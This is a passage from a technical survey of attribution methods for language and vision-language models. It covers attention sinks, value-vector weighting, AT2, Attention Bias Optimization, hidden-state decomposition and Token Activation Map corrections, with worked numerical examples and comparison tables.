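With $w = 0.7$, the first token gets 92 percent of the credit after six layers. After 32 layers, the depth of LLaMA-2-7B, all other tokens together share about one millionth of it. A weight of 0.1 per layer still gives the first token 81 percent at that depth. This is an extreme form of the bias towards the start that Abnar and Zuidema warned about.

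A correction that tracks how much each head adds would be better than dropping the first token and rescaling the other weights to sum to one. Dropping only the first token leaves the delimiters in place. Rescaling is also a problem when a head has no relevant information to retrieve. If such a head puts 98 percent of its weight on the sink, the other 2 percent may be scattered almost at random, and rescaling inflates it until the head counts as much as one that retrieves the answer.

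### Weighting by the value vectors

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed such a correction before the term "attention sink" existed. A head's output at position $i$ is a sum with one vector per token, and they score each token by the length of its vector:

$$\lVert a_{ij}\, f(x_j) \rVert, \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

Here $x_j$ is the hidden state at position $j$, $W^V$ and $b^V$ turn it into a value vector, and $W^O$ maps that vector back into the hidden state. Including $W^O$ matters because it can shrink a large value vector or enlarge a small one.

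They tested this on 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs with BERT, a model that reads text in both directions to fill in masked words. BERT's heads put much of their weight on separator tokens, commas and full stops, but the weighted vectors for these tokens were short, so the tokens contributed little. For separators, the weight and the length of $f(x)$ had a rank correlation of −0.69, meaning that $f(x)$ tended to be shorter where the weight was larger. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops and close to zero for ordinary tokens.

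Common words received less influence in the same way, because their vectors tended to be shorter. The rank correlation between frequency rank and vector length was 0.75, while the attention weights had almost no relation to frequency. Weighting by value vectors should therefore also reduce the credit for words like "the" and "of". In a German-to-English translation model, the corrected scores matched words with their translations more accurately than the raw weights did, judged against matches that human annotators had marked independently of the model.

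The correction changes little for ordinary tokens, though. In BERT, the length of $f(x)$ typically varied by only about 22 percent around its average, so an ordinary token with a large weight will still get a high score. The lengths also ignore direction. If one token adds a vector of length 0.4 and another adds its exact opposite, the two cancel, but both get a score of 0.4. A long vector may also change the hidden state without affecting the target's logit.

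The formula also describes only one attention block and leaves out the feed-forward networks. Hidden states in the upper layers mix information from many tokens, so a large contribution from a position may not come from the word there. Kobayashi and colleagues showed that BERT's separators contribute little inside its attention heads, but they did not test whether the scores predict how removing a word from the prompt changes a text generator's output.

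### What happens when the sink is removed

Removing sinks is often harmful, even if they contribute almost nothing. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) examined texts of 4,096 tokens and found that the first token often received more than half of the last token's attention in all but the two lowest layers. Removing the initial tokens badly damaged the model's predictions, because it removed a large part of the softmax denominator.

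In the three-token head above, for example, removing "The" raises the weights on "nine" and "museum" from 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.67 and 0.33, so each adds a vector 3.3 times as long as before. "The" supplied almost no content, but the attention it received kept the other tokens' contributions small. Without it, a head that should have added little to the model's computation adds much more. The experiment with Gemma 7B is consistent with this, since changes spread further through the model once the first token was removed.

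A sink token can have a high ablation score and a low value-norm score, and both can be accurate. The ablation score measures the effect of removing the token, while the value-norm score measures how much content the attention heads took from it. An auditor who wants to know where a fact came from needs the value-norm score, not the ablation score. A low value-norm score does not show that the token can be deleted safely.

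Replacing the first token is more informative than deleting it. Almost any token becomes a sink in that position, so a replacement should absorb attention in the softmax as the original did, and any remaining change in the prediction comes mostly from the word's meaning. Swapping "The" for "Our" in the museum example was a fair test for this reason. The natural replacement for a delimiter is another delimiter, but a full stop also marks the end of a sentence, so the swap can still change the text's structure.

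The first token's ablation score also depends on how the token is deleted, so two studies could report very different scores for the same token. If the model reads the shortened text from scratch, the second token becomes the first and can turn into a new sink. If the software discards only the old sink's stored key and value, as can happen when it saves memory during long generations, the later tokens have no replacement sink.

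### Learning which heads to use

The value-norm correction treats every head alike, but attention predicts the effect of deleting a token much better in some heads than in others. In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Phi-3.5-mini an account of a football game and asked for a kicker's shortest field goal. One head in layer 19 attended to the three field-goal distances that the model mentioned in its answer, while two other heads attended to seemingly unrelated words. When scores were averaged over all heads, an apparently arbitrary token had the highest score.

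AT2 therefore weights the heads differently. For a piece of context $i$, which can be a token or a sentence, its score is

$$w_i = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \theta_{\ell h}\, A_{\ell h}(i),$$

where $A_{\ell h}(i)$ is the attention from the generated text to that piece in head $h$ of layer $\ell$, summed over the piece's tokens and averaged over the generated tokens. The coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ belongs to the head and stays the same for every text. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so there are 1,024 coefficients to learn.

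Suppose one head gives a full stop a weight of 0.7 and the number "21" a weight of 0.1, while another gives them 0.05 and 0.6. The plain average is higher for the full stop, at 0.375 compared with 0.35 for "21". If deleting the full stop rarely affects the answer but deleting "21" does, the first head's weights predict the effects badly, so its coefficient shrinks. With coefficients of 0 for the first head and 1 for the second, the scores become 0.05 for the full stop and 0.6 for "21".

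To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 training examples and made 32 random ablations of each. Each ablation masks attention to about half the tokens in every head, and the model then recomputes the probability of its original response. AT2's prediction for an ablation is the sum of the remaining tokens' scores. Training adjusts the coefficients so that these sums correlate as strongly as possible with the recomputed probabilities, which are first transformed to stretch out values near 0 and 1.

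Training AT2 takes 64,000 forward passes, once per model. Scoring a new text then takes less than half the time of one forward pass, even when the software has to recompute the attention weights. ContextCite fits a separate surrogate model to each text, which takes at least 32 passes for similar accuracy. AT2 therefore uses less compute in total after about 2,000 explanations. For someone who wants to examine ten answers, direct ablation uses less compute than training AT2.

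The main tests covered summarisation and question answering on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, with 400 examples from each of four datasets. They measured how much the log-probability of the response fell after deleting the five highest-scoring pieces, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects of random ablations. On both measures, AT2 performed about as well as surrogate models fitted with many ablations and better than gradients or averaged attention, which did especially poorly on Phi-3.5-mini. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. AT2 also did well at attributing a reasoning model's final answers to its written reasoning.

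These results seem to conflict with the password test, in which AT2 gave 94 percent of its score to distractor text at 10,000 tokens, partly because the ablation and password tests penalise different errors. Suppose AT2 gives each of 9,928 distractor tokens a score of 1. A random ablation leaves about half of them, so the remaining scores almost always add up to within 100 of 4,964. This nearly constant sum hardly affects the correlation between predicted and actual effects, but the distractor scores make up most of the total score, which sharply lowers the Hit Ratio. The ablation tests also resemble AT2's training objective, which gives it an advantage over gradients, which are not trained on ablations.

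AT2 is also limited by having a single coefficient for each head, which scales everything the head attends to. More training data cannot remove this limit. If a useful head puts 0.7 of its weight on a full stop and 0.2 on the answer, no coefficient can reverse that order, though other heads may compensate. The formula ignores the value vectors, which would show the difference between the two tokens. A natural extension would be to multiply each weight by the length of the corresponding value vector before learning the coefficients, which would need little extra computation.

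Sinks also affect the training signal. Masking a full stop that serves as a sink redistributes its attention weight among the remaining tokens and can change the response's probability. AT2 would then be right to give the full stop some credit, because it predicts the effect of masking, even though the full stop supplied no information. This may account for part of the credit on punctuation in the password test, but a heat map cannot show how much.

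### Learning which tokens to amplify

Zhang and colleagues' own method, Attention Bias Optimization (ABO), changes the attention and measures the effect on the prediction. It grew out of their prompt with contradictory passwords, in which "Yin" came first and "Vin" second. They added a positive bias to the matches of every token in the second password sentence. Adding $\alpha$ to a match multiplies the token's weight by $e^{\alpha}$ before the weights are rescaled to sum to one, so a bias of 0.7 roughly doubles the weight relative to the others. As they increased the bias, the probability of "Vin" rose from about 14 to 40 percent, the probability of "Yin" fell, and the model's answer switched.

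ABO searches for the biases that make a given target more probable. Each context token $i$ gets one bias $\alpha_i$, which applies in every head and every layer, and the model's own weights stay fixed. The method minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\alpha) = -\log p_\alpha(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(\alpha_i), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $p_\alpha(y \mid x)$ is the probability of target $y$ given context $x$ with the biases in place. The first term rewards biases that raise this probability. The second penalises large biases, so that only tokens that help the prediction should keep them. The constant $\lambda$, between 0.1 and 1, sets the strength of the penalty.

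The size of the learned bias is the attribution score. The original attention weight is not included, so receiving 70 percent of the attention does not in itself raise a sink's score. This is the main difference from AT2, which can reduce the influence of sink heads but still calculates its scores from their attention weights. Zhang and colleagues also tried a separate bias for each head and layer. On a 1,000-token prompt for LLaMA-2-7B, that would require about a million parameters instead of 1,000. The optimisation became unstable and the scores were no better.

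The next table compares ABO with AT2 on the password test. The last two columns give the average score of a relevant token divided by that of a distractor token.

| Model and prompt length | AT2 Hit Ratio | ABO Hit Ratio | AT2, relevant ÷ distractor | ABO, relevant ÷ distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, 1K tokens | 21.15% | 41.75% | 3.3 | 8.8 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, 4K | 6.62% | 18.83% | 3.7 | 12.1 |
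| Mistral-7B, 1K | 20.43% | 45.34% | 3.3 | 10.7 |
| Mistral-7B, 10K | 5.59% | 15.43% | 8.2 | 25.2 |

ABO separates relevant from irrelevant tokens about three times as well as AT2, and the advantage holds on both models. But ABO still gives most of its score to the distractor text. On LLaMA-2-7B, the distractor's share is 58 percent at 1,000 tokens and 81 percent at 4,000, and on Mistral it is 85 percent at 10,000. With answers of several tokens, ABO's Hit Ratio is a few points lower. Some of its lead may also come from the penalty, which favors concentrated scores.

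ABO's better scores require more compute. Each target token needs its own optimisation of 50 to 200 steps, and every step runs the model forward and backward. Explaining each token of a 200-token answer separately would take at least 10,000 steps. AT2 needs less than one forward pass.

The penalty also has a mathematical weakness. Adding a constant to every match doesn't change the softmax output, so subtracting the same number from all the biases lowers the penalty without changing the prediction. Repeating the subtraction brings the penalty arbitrarily close to zero. No finite set of biases therefore minimises the loss, and the scores depend partly on where the optimiser starts and when it stops. Zhang and colleagues start from random biases and stop early once the target's probability settles. They attribute the variation in results between runs to the irregular shape of the loss, but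 the fact that a constant shift doesn't affect the prediction could also contribute.

### Could the model use a token, or did it?

Zhang and colleagues argue that if more attention to a token reliably makes the target more probable, the token must matter to that target. But this shows only the effect of increasing attention to the token, which the model may not have used in the original run.

Their experiment on correcting mistakes shows this gap. One problem describes a dance class of 20 students: 20 percent take contemporary dance, 25 percent of the remaining students take jazz, and the rest take hip-hop. The model took 25 percent of all 20 students and answered that 55 percent chose hip-hop. After the researchers added a bias to the word "remaining", it gave the correct answer, 60 percent. They chose 50 problems in which the model had misread or overlooked a word, and selected the words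 to amplify by hand. Amplification corrected 45 of the answers. It worked in the dance problem because the model had overlooked "remaining". If ABO were used to explain the answer "60", it could attribute to "remaining" a prediction that the model had not made.

ABO normally explains a token that the model did write, which reduces the gap but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose a prompt contains the same password twice and the model copies it from the first sentence. Amplifying the second copy may also make the password more probable, so ABO can credit a sentence the model didn't use. ABO can also credit a sink that contains nothing about the password, because raising the sink's match reduces the output of heads that were picking up noise from the essay, which makes the password more probable.

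The opposite error can occur when the model already relies fully on a token. If a password token has 98 percent of a head's attention, a bias of 1 raises this only to 99.3 percent, so the prediction can hardly improve. The penalty then lowers the token's bias along with the others, until lowering it further would noticeably hurt the prediction. ABO then behaves less like a test of amplification and more like ablation, which is closer to what an auditor usually wants to know.

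Zhang and colleagues took prompts that tend to provoke toxic text from Mistral-7B and replaced the tokens that each method identified as responsible with blanks. The average toxicity score fell from 0.53 to 0.24 with ABO and to 0.28 with AT2. This is some direct evidence that ABO selects important tokens, but the small gap to AT2 has no error bars, and the test does not show whether the thousands of lower attribution scores are meaningful.

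A stricter check would start from the unmodified model and lower the match of one high-scoring token at a time. If the target's probability falls, the model was relying on that token. If it stays the same, the token may only have been a possible source, or the model may have used another copy of the information instead. Lowering both copies together would distinguish these cases, and it would take only a few forward passes for the tokens at the top of a heat map.

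## Activations inherited from earlier tokens, and methods that subtract them

Some attribution methods compute a token's score from hidden states instead of attention weights, so an attention sink doesn't score highly just because its attention weight is large. But hidden states in the upper layers mix information from many tokens, so a score computed from the hidden state at one position may have little to do with the token there.

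### How a hidden state picks up earlier words

The *logit lens* applies the output layer to a hidden state from any position or layer to show how strongly that state promotes a given vocabulary token.

Suppose a text contains "Paris" followed by a comma, and hidden states have two coordinates. The vector for "Paris" is (1, 0) and the vector for the comma is (0, 1). An attention head at the comma attends to "Paris" with a weight of 0.6 and adds 0.6 times its vector to the comma's, so the comma's hidden state becomes (0.6, 1). If the output layer's vector for "France" is (2, 0), the logit for "France" at the comma is 1.2. A heat map of these logits shows the 1.2 at the comma, although all of it comes from "Paris".

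The score is correct, because information that favours "France" is present at the comma, and a later head may fetch it from there instead of from "Paris". The mistake is to read the score for a position as a score for the word at that position, which is a question mismatch.

### Splitting a hidden state by source

*Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) traces each part of a hidden state back to the token it came from. The vector $\mathbf{x}_{l,i,k}$ is the part of position $i$'s hidden state at layer $l$ that originates in token $k$. Before the first layer, each position's hidden state comes only from its own token.

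Each layer then updates the parts separately. Attention is a weighted sum once the weights are known, so the method applies the same weights to every part. Normalization divides each part by the standard deviation of the complete hidden state. The feed-forward network is not linear, so the method replaces each neuron's activation function with its tangent line at the input the neuron actually received. Constants that belong to no token go into a separate term. At the output layer, the logits at position $i$ are

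$$\mathbf{z}_i = \sum_{k=1}^{i} \mathbf{z}'_{i,k} + \mathbf{b}_i,$$

where $\mathbf{z}'_{i,k}$ is the contribution of token $k$ and $\mathbf{b}_i$ collects the constants. In the example with the comma, the method would assign 1.2 to "Paris" and 0 to the comma.

Oh and Schuler call the decomposition exact because the parts add up to the original logits, but each part need not equal the effect of deleting its token. The attention weights, standard deviations and tangent slopes all come from the run with the complete text, and deleting a word would change them. Their importance score is the drop in the next word's log-probability when $\mathbf{z}'_{i,k}$ is subtracted from the logits, but none of their three experiments compares this with removing the word. The method also takes a lot of computation, since a text of 1,000 tokens has about 500,000 parts per layer, compared with 1,000 ordinary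 hidden states.

They applied the score to the 125-million-parameter version of the OPT language model. For each of 162,882 predicted words in an English corpus, they picked the context word with the highest score and looked for what best explained that score. Collocation, or how strongly two words occur together (such as "wedding" before "groom" or "medical" before "hospital"), explained the most. Grammatical dependencies came next, while coreference, in which two expressions refer to the same thing, added very little.

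When the model had to predict a singular proper noun that referred to something already mentioned, the highest-scoring context word belonged to an earlier mention 61 percent of the time. For personal pronouns the figure was 27 percent, below the 37 percent that Oh and Schuler got by always choosing the most recent pronoun. They explain that the figure was higher for proper nouns because these often recur word for word.

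Much of what this model takes from earlier text comes from related words and earlier copies of the same word, and both help the prediction by this measure. A method that treats related earlier tokens as contamination may therefore remove useful evidence.

### Context contamination

The term comes from research on vision-language models, which process images as well as text. The model divides an image into patches and gives each patch a position in the sequence, as if it were a token. For each word the model generates, an attribution map gives every patch a score.

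Chen, Tan and Shen (2026), in *Listening makes Vision Clear for VLMs*, state a proposition about these maps. It concerns a transformer in which positions attend only to themselves and earlier positions. The condition is that at least one head used by the attribution method can give non-zero attention from position $j$ to some earlier position. The hidden state at $j$ then depends on the previous context, and so does any map computed from it. More precisely, there are two prefixes $\mathcal{T}$ and $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}$ such that, for the same image and the same target token,

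$$\mathcal{T} \neq \tilde{\mathcal{T}} \quad\text{and}\quad A_j \neq \tilde{A}_j,$$

where $A_j$ and $\tilde{A}_j$ are the maps under each prefix.

In a map made of attention weights, an earlier word can have this effect in two ways. It can change the hidden state at $j$, and therefore the query used to attend to the image, or it can draw attention weight away from the image.

Practically every text generator meets the condition, but the proposition only establishes that some change of prefix changes the map. It doesn't estimate the size of the change or show that the change is an error. A map for "bank" should look different after "river" than after "money". Chen and colleagues want the map to depend only on the image and the target word. That is reasonable for locating an object in a photograph, but it makes no sense for a text-only model, where the earlier tokens are the evidence.

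### Token Activation Map

*Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a correction for vision-language models called Token Activation Map (TAM). In the paper's opening example, a caption mentions a plate and then a fork. The ordinary map for "fork" also highlights areas associated with "plate", and TAM is designed to remove this overlap.

The raw map for the $i$-th token of the answer is a logit-lens reading at the image positions:

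$$A_i = \left[F^v w_{t_i}\right]_+$$

The rows of $F^v$ are the hidden states of the image patches, $w_{t_i}$ is the output layer's vector for token $t_i$, and the brackets turn negative values into zero. TAM computes such a map for every token in the prompt and the answer so far. It then averages the earlier maps into an *interference map*:

$$E_i = \sum_k \frac{r_i^k}{\sum_m r_i^m + \epsilon}\, A_k$$

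The weight $r_i^k$ is the relevance of context token $k$ to the target. TAM computes it by reading the target's logit from the hidden state at text position $k$, again setting negative values to zero. The constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If token $k$ is identical to the target, TAM sets $r_i^k = 0$. Otherwise, a second mention of "fork" would lose its activation on the patches that show the fork.

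TAM next chooses a scale $s$ that makes $sE$ as close as possible to $A$ in the least-squares sense:

$$s = \frac{A \cdot E}{E \cdot E}$$

Take an image with three patches that show a plate, a tablecloth and a fork. The raw map for "fork" is $A = (6, 1, 4)$ and the interference map is $E = (4, 0, 1)$. Then $A \cdot E = 28$ and $E \cdot E = 17$, so $s \approx 1.65$. Subtracting gives

$$A - sE \approx (-0.59,\ 1,\ 2.35),$$

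which becomes (0, 1, 2.35) after negative values go to zero. The plate had the highest score before the subtraction and now has none, while the fork patch comes first.

TAM also applies a *rank Gaussian filter* to suppress isolated bright patches before it sets negative values to zero. The filter slides a window of three by three patches over the map, sorts the nine scores, and averages them with the largest weight on the median. A lone bright patch among dark ones is at the end of the sorted scores, so it gets less weight. The weights fall off more slowly where the scores in the window vary more.

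### Where the overlap comes from

The obvious explanation for the overlap is that the hidden state for "fork" already contained information about "plate". Fanelli, Cetinic and colleagues (2026) give this explanation in *Understanding How MLLMs Describe Artworks Using Token Activation Maps*, which applies TAM to descriptions of 1,000 popular paintings. In their example, a caption mentions a horse and then its rider. They say the map for "rider" spreads over the horse because the hidden state for "rider" still carries information about the earlier word.

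This doesn't fit the formula for the raw map, which uses the hidden states at the image positions, not at the position of "rider". In the sequence that Chen and colleagues describe, the image comes first, then the prompt, then the answer, and no position can attend to later ones. The image's hidden states therefore contain nothing from the caption, so changing "plate" to "bowl" would not change the raw map for "fork". The contamination proposition doesn't apply either, because it covers maps computed from the target's own position.

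The overlap more likely comes from similar words and from image patches that share information. "Fork" and "plate" appear in similar texts, so the output layer's vectors for them may point in similar directions. Image patches also exchange information, so a patch on the plate may contain information about the fork beside it. Both causes would produce the overlap whatever the caption said. If so, TAM is using the caption's other words as a comparison, much as other methods subtract the score of an alternative token, and isn't removing anything inherited from the caption. Its corrected map does depend on the earlier words, unlike the raw map.

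The statistics in the paper's supplementary material show that related tokens have more similar maps, but they don't identify the cause. The correlation between how related two tokens are and how far apart their maps are is −0.16 for randomly paired tokens and −0.36 for the most related pairs. The maps could be similar because related objects, such as forks and plates, tend to lie next to each other. A placebo test replaced the target's map with that of a random earlier token, and the overlap with the correct object fell to 6.2 percent. This shows that the maps differ between tokens, but not that the subtracted part was interference.

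### Giving unrelated words more weight

*Predictive context residualization* (PCR), from Liang, Huang and colleagues' *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2026), uses the same least-squares subtraction but reverses the weighting. It compares the model's 50 most probable next tokens at each earlier text position with its 50 most probable at the target. This gives a relatedness score $r_j$ between 0 and 1, with higher-ranked tokens counting more. PCR then weights each earlier token's map in proportion to $1 - r_j$.

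If two earlier tokens have relatedness 0.9 and 0.1 to the target, weights proportional to relatedness would be 90 and 10 percent, but PCR uses 10 and 90 percent. PCR's rationale is that the maps of closely related tokens probably contain real evidence for the target, whereas the map of an unrelated word shows mostly background activation. TAM's rationale is that related tokens cause the interference. If that were right, reversing the weights should make the maps noticeably worse at finding objects.

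Both papers test this with captions of photographs in which people have outlined the objects. For a noun, an automatic threshold turns the map into a black-and-white mask, and the score is the area that the mask shares with the outlined object, divided by the area that either covers. For a function word such as "is", the score is the share of the image where the map stays below a threshold taken from the nouns. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two. The table shows results in percent for Qwen2-VL-2B on the COCO Caption dataset.

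| Correction | Objects | Function words | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.23 | 51.93 | 30.14 |
| Filter only | 24.82 | 43.34 | 31.57 |
| TAM's subtraction only | 22.41 | 69.03 | 33.84 |
| Filter and subtraction, equal weights | 27.84 | 49.85 | 35.72 |
| Filter and subtraction, more weight on related words (TAM) | 27.37 | 68.44 | 39.10 |
| Filter and subtraction, more weight on unrelated words (PCR) | 27.07 | 91.43 | 41.78 |

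The three ways of weighting the earlier words score within 0.8 points of each other on objects, and equal weights do best. All three beat the filter alone, so subtraction helps, but the choice of words used for the interference map hardly matters. This counts against the idea that related words such as "plate" are the main source of the interference. PCR's large advantage comes from function words.

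The function-word score is a weak measure, though. A blank map gets 100 percent, and attention rollout gets 96.5 percent while scoring only 5.74 on objects. TAM's supplementary material lists personal pronouns as function words, so a map for "she" that highlights the woman in the photograph counts as a failure. The score measures how plausible a map looks, so a method can score well by darkening function words whether or not the model used the image to predict them.

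On COCO Caption, TAM's combined score was 5.5 to 11.0 points higher than the uncorrected map's for seven models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. On GranDf, a dataset with longer descriptions, TAM raised Qwen2-VL-2B's object score only from 17.85 to 18.65, and most of the gain in the combined score again came from function words.

### Tests that hold the text fixed

Li, Wang and colleagues deliberately chose plausibility because, they argue, masking part of an image changes the text the model generates, so the token under study may disappear and its probabilities before and after masking are not comparable. A researcher can avoid this problem by feeding the model the original caption with the altered image and measuring the probability of the same token after the same prefix. ContextCite does this with text by deleting sentences and rescoring the original response.

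Liang, Huang and colleagues ran such a test for words that name objects. They replaced the highest-scoring tenth of the image with a neutral baseline and measured how much the target's log-probability fell. The last column shows results for their complete method, which combines PCR with averaging the maps from three sizes of the same image.

| Model | Uncorrected map | TAM | PCR with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
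| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0.871 | 0.942 | 1.205 |
| InternVL2.5-2B | 0.164 | 0.758 | 1.043 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 0.123 | 1.067 | 1.242 |
| InternVL3-2B | 0.188 | 0.968 | 1.260 |

The patches TAM highlights matter more to the prediction than those the uncorrected map highlights, especially on the InternVL models. On Qwen2-VL-2B, the model used for most of TAM's published results, the difference is small. The test doesn't separate the effect of subtraction from that of filtering, however, because it has no row with the filter alone. The uncorrected map has isolated bright patches that waste part of the budget, so removing them with the filter could account for much of the improvement.

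### Evidence that two tokens share

The main objection to subtraction is that two words may rightly depend on the same evidence. Suppose a caption mentions a dog and later calls it "the animal". If both words have the map (0, 5, 1), and "dog" supplies the whole interference map, then $s = 1$ and subtraction leaves nothing in the map for "animal". The exemption for identical tokens would not help, because "dog" and "animal" are different tokens, as even "dog" and "dogs" usually are.

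This follows from how least squares works. The scale $s$ doesn't estimate how much of the map came from elsewhere. It removes everything that a multiple of $E$ can account for, whether or not that part is interference. If $\theta$ is the real evidence for the target, the subtraction removes

$$\frac{\theta \cdot E}{E \cdot E}\,E$$

from it. This is zero only if the real evidence and the interference map have no patch in common. Liang, Huang and colleagues derive this bias themselves and acknowledge that the interference map may contain useful evidence.

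They also measured how much activation PCR removes, using 479 object words with outlined objects. PCR removed 58 percent of the activation inside the outline and 83 percent outside it, so the remaining activation is more concentrated on the object. For example, if half of the activation lay inside the outline before PCR, about 71 percent of what remained would lie inside it afterwards.

The subtraction is also less selective than these figures suggest, since it removed 79 percent of the total activation for object words and 88 percent for function words. Some of the activation lost inside the outlines may have been interference, so the 42 percent doesn't prove that PCR destroyed evidence. A clearer test would compare words that share an object with an earlier word to words that don't. If the first group lost much more activation inside the outlines, the reason would probably be that those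 words share evidence with earlier ones. Photo captions are a fairly easy case, because most nouns in a short caption name different things.

The loss matters most to someone who uses the size of the scores. TAM puts the corrected image scores and the text token scores on one scale so that users can compare the model's reliance on image and text, but it does not correct the text scores. In the fork example, the correction lowers the highest image score from 6 to 2.35. A text token with a score of 3 would appear half as important as the best patch before the correction and more important than any patch after it. TAM's supplementary material concludes that InternVL2.5-8B overemphasizes text, partly because its text scores are so prominent. Correcting only the image scores may have contributed to that impression.

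### Querying from the prompt

Chen and colleagues instead avoid the generated prefix by putting the word of interest in the prompt, directly after the image, and reading the last-layer attention from that word to the image patches. Generated tokens come later, so they cannot influence the result. In one of their examples, TAM highlights a duck's wing when the query is about its neck.

Markers that separate images from text can attend to much of the image without referring to anything in it. PV-TAM averages the attention maps of the two markers next to the target word, subtracts the average from the target's map, and sets negative values to zero. This resembles the correction for attention sinks, except that it estimates the useless attention from neighbouring tokens instead of value vectors. It assumes that the markers carry almost no meaning and that their maps share the target's bias.

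The next table gives the percentage of the map's total that falls on the correct region, which is the same kind of measure as the Hit Ratio. The first three rows are for parts of objects, such as a bicycle seat, and the last two are for whole objects that a phrase describes.

| Model and dataset | PV-TAM from the prompt | PV-TAM from the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B, PartImageNet | 4.87 | 4.19 |
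| Qwen2-VL-7B, PartImageNet | 9.67 | 4.96 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, PartImageNet | 7.60 | 8.42 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, RefCOCO | 15.77 | 4.39 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, RefCOCO | 8.98 | 5.84 |

Querying from the prompt helps in four of the five comparisons, but the benefit varies a lot. On Qwen2-VL-2B, TAM reached 8.13 percent, well ahead of both versions of PV-TAM. Correcting for the markers seems to matter more than where the query comes from. Without that correction, the prompt version on Qwen2.5-VL-7B dropped from 7.60 to 4.27 percent on PartImageNet and from 8.98 to 3.30 percent on RefCOCO.

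The PartImageNet figures are also inconsistent. A second measure divides by the activation on the foreground object instead of the whole image. Since the foreground is only part of the image, the second measure can't be lower than the first for the same map. But for Qwen2-VL-7B, Chen and colleagues report 9.67 percent on the first measure and 7.26 percent on the second. Unless the two columns cover different images, at least one of them is wrong.

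Even with reliable figures, a prompt query would not explain an answer. It shows which patches the model associates with "fork" when the user supplies the word. If the model mentions a fork that isn't in the picture, the query will still highlight some patches, but it can't show why the model wrote the word. Words before the query in the prompt can also influence it.

### Reading text positions through the output layer

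*Unveiling and Manipulating Prompt Influence in Large Language Models* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) presents *Token Distribution Dynamics* (TDD), the method for text that is most similar to these. TDD applies the output layer to the final hidden state at every prompt position. TAM obtains its text scores the same way, but those scores have an obvious flaw, because the final hidden state at position $i$ is used to predict the token at position $i+1$. After "a plate and a", the logit for "fork" may be high at the second "a", but this is weak evidence that "a" is important.

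The forward variant of TDD tries to correct this by subtracting the previous position's reading. Let $p_i(w)$ be the probability of token $w$ read at position $i$. For a target $w_t$ and an alternative $w_a$,

$$r_i = p_i(w_t) - p_i(w_a), \qquad c_i = r_i - r_{i-1},$$

and the first token's score is $c_1 = r_1$. The value $r_{i-1}$ stands for what the model already expected before token $i$, so the difference should be what token $i$ added. The scores sum to $r_n$, the final preference for the target, and computing them takes one forward pass. The method also works without an alternative, by setting $p_i(w_a)$ to zero.

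The difficulty is that each reading is a prediction of a different word. Feng and colleagues give the example "This design is quite novel and fantastic. I really", which the model continues with "like" instead of "hate". Neither verb is likely to follow "novel" or "fantastic", so $r_i$ stays near zero until the end. If it is 0 after "fantastic", 0.01 after "I" and 0.60 after "really", then "really" gets a score of 0.59 and "fantastic" gets 0, even though replacing "fantastic" with "awful" might reverse the prediction. The subtraction removes what the model already predicted at earlier positions, but it attributes information that becomes useful only later to the token where that information first affects the prediction.

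The backward variant avoids this by always predicting the same next word. It gives the model only "really", then "I really", and so on, adding one earlier token at a time. Each token's score is the change in preference when that token is added. "Fantastic" can now get credit because "I really" is already in the text when it is added. The method needs one forward pass per token, and the scores depend on the order of addition. If a prompt contains the same password twice, the later copy may get nearly all the credit because the model can already answer before the earlier copy is added.

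Feng and colleagues tested both variants, and their sum, on short sentences from a grammar benchmark. They replaced all tokens with spaces, restored them in order of score, highest first, and measured the average probability of the target relative to the alternative. A higher average means a better ranking.

| Method | GPT-2 large | LLaMA2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 63.72 | 59.95 |
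| Attention rollout | 64.13 | 59.09 |
| TDD, forward | 67.28 | 62.80 |
| TDD, backward | 70.46 | 63.71 |
| TDD, sum of both | 69.95 | 65.51 |

The backward variant beats the forward one on both models, as the example suggests, though by less than one point on LLaMA2-7B. In a second test, which removed tokens from the highest score downward, the forward variant did slightly better on LLaMA2-7B. The prompts are also very short, such as "Joel complains about those", and the deciding word is often the last. TDD's good results on single sentences evidently don't extend to long prompts, since in the password test on LLaMA2-7B it gave 84 percent of its score to distractor text at 1,000 tokens.

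### Subtracting one text map from another

TAM's subtraction could in principle also work on text scores, but the objection about shared evidence is much stronger there. The words of a statement in a summary usually come from the same source sentence, whereas words like "plate" and "fork" in a caption usually belong to different image patches.

Suppose a model summarises a report of three sentences, the second of which states that revenue fell by 12 percent. The scores for "12" over the three sentences are (1, 8, 1). The earlier words of the summary, "Revenue fell by", also came from the second sentence, and their weighted average is (0, 8, 1). The scale is $65/65 = 1$, so the corrected map is (1, 0, 0). The score of the sentence that contains the figure falls to zero, and only an unrelated sentence keeps a positive score. PCR's weights would help only if the less related words of the summary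 drew on other sentences.

Similarly, Oh and Schuler found that the context words that contributed most to a prediction were often collocates or earlier copies of the predicted word. TAM's relevance weights would select many of the collocates for subtraction, and its exemption would protect only the exact copies.

Splitting a hidden state by source avoids this problem because it doesn't reduce one target's scores based on other targets. The same sentence can therefore receive a large contribution score for both "fell" and "12". In the comma example, splitting reassigns credit from the comma to "Paris", whereas subtraction can only lower the comma's score.

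## Credit for grammar, position and word frequency

Even after correcting for attention sinks and mixed hidden states, the token just before the target often gets the highest score. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) uses the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Gradient times input gives the most credit to "from", but this does little to explain why the model wrote "barking" rather than another verb.

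### Why the last word scores so highly

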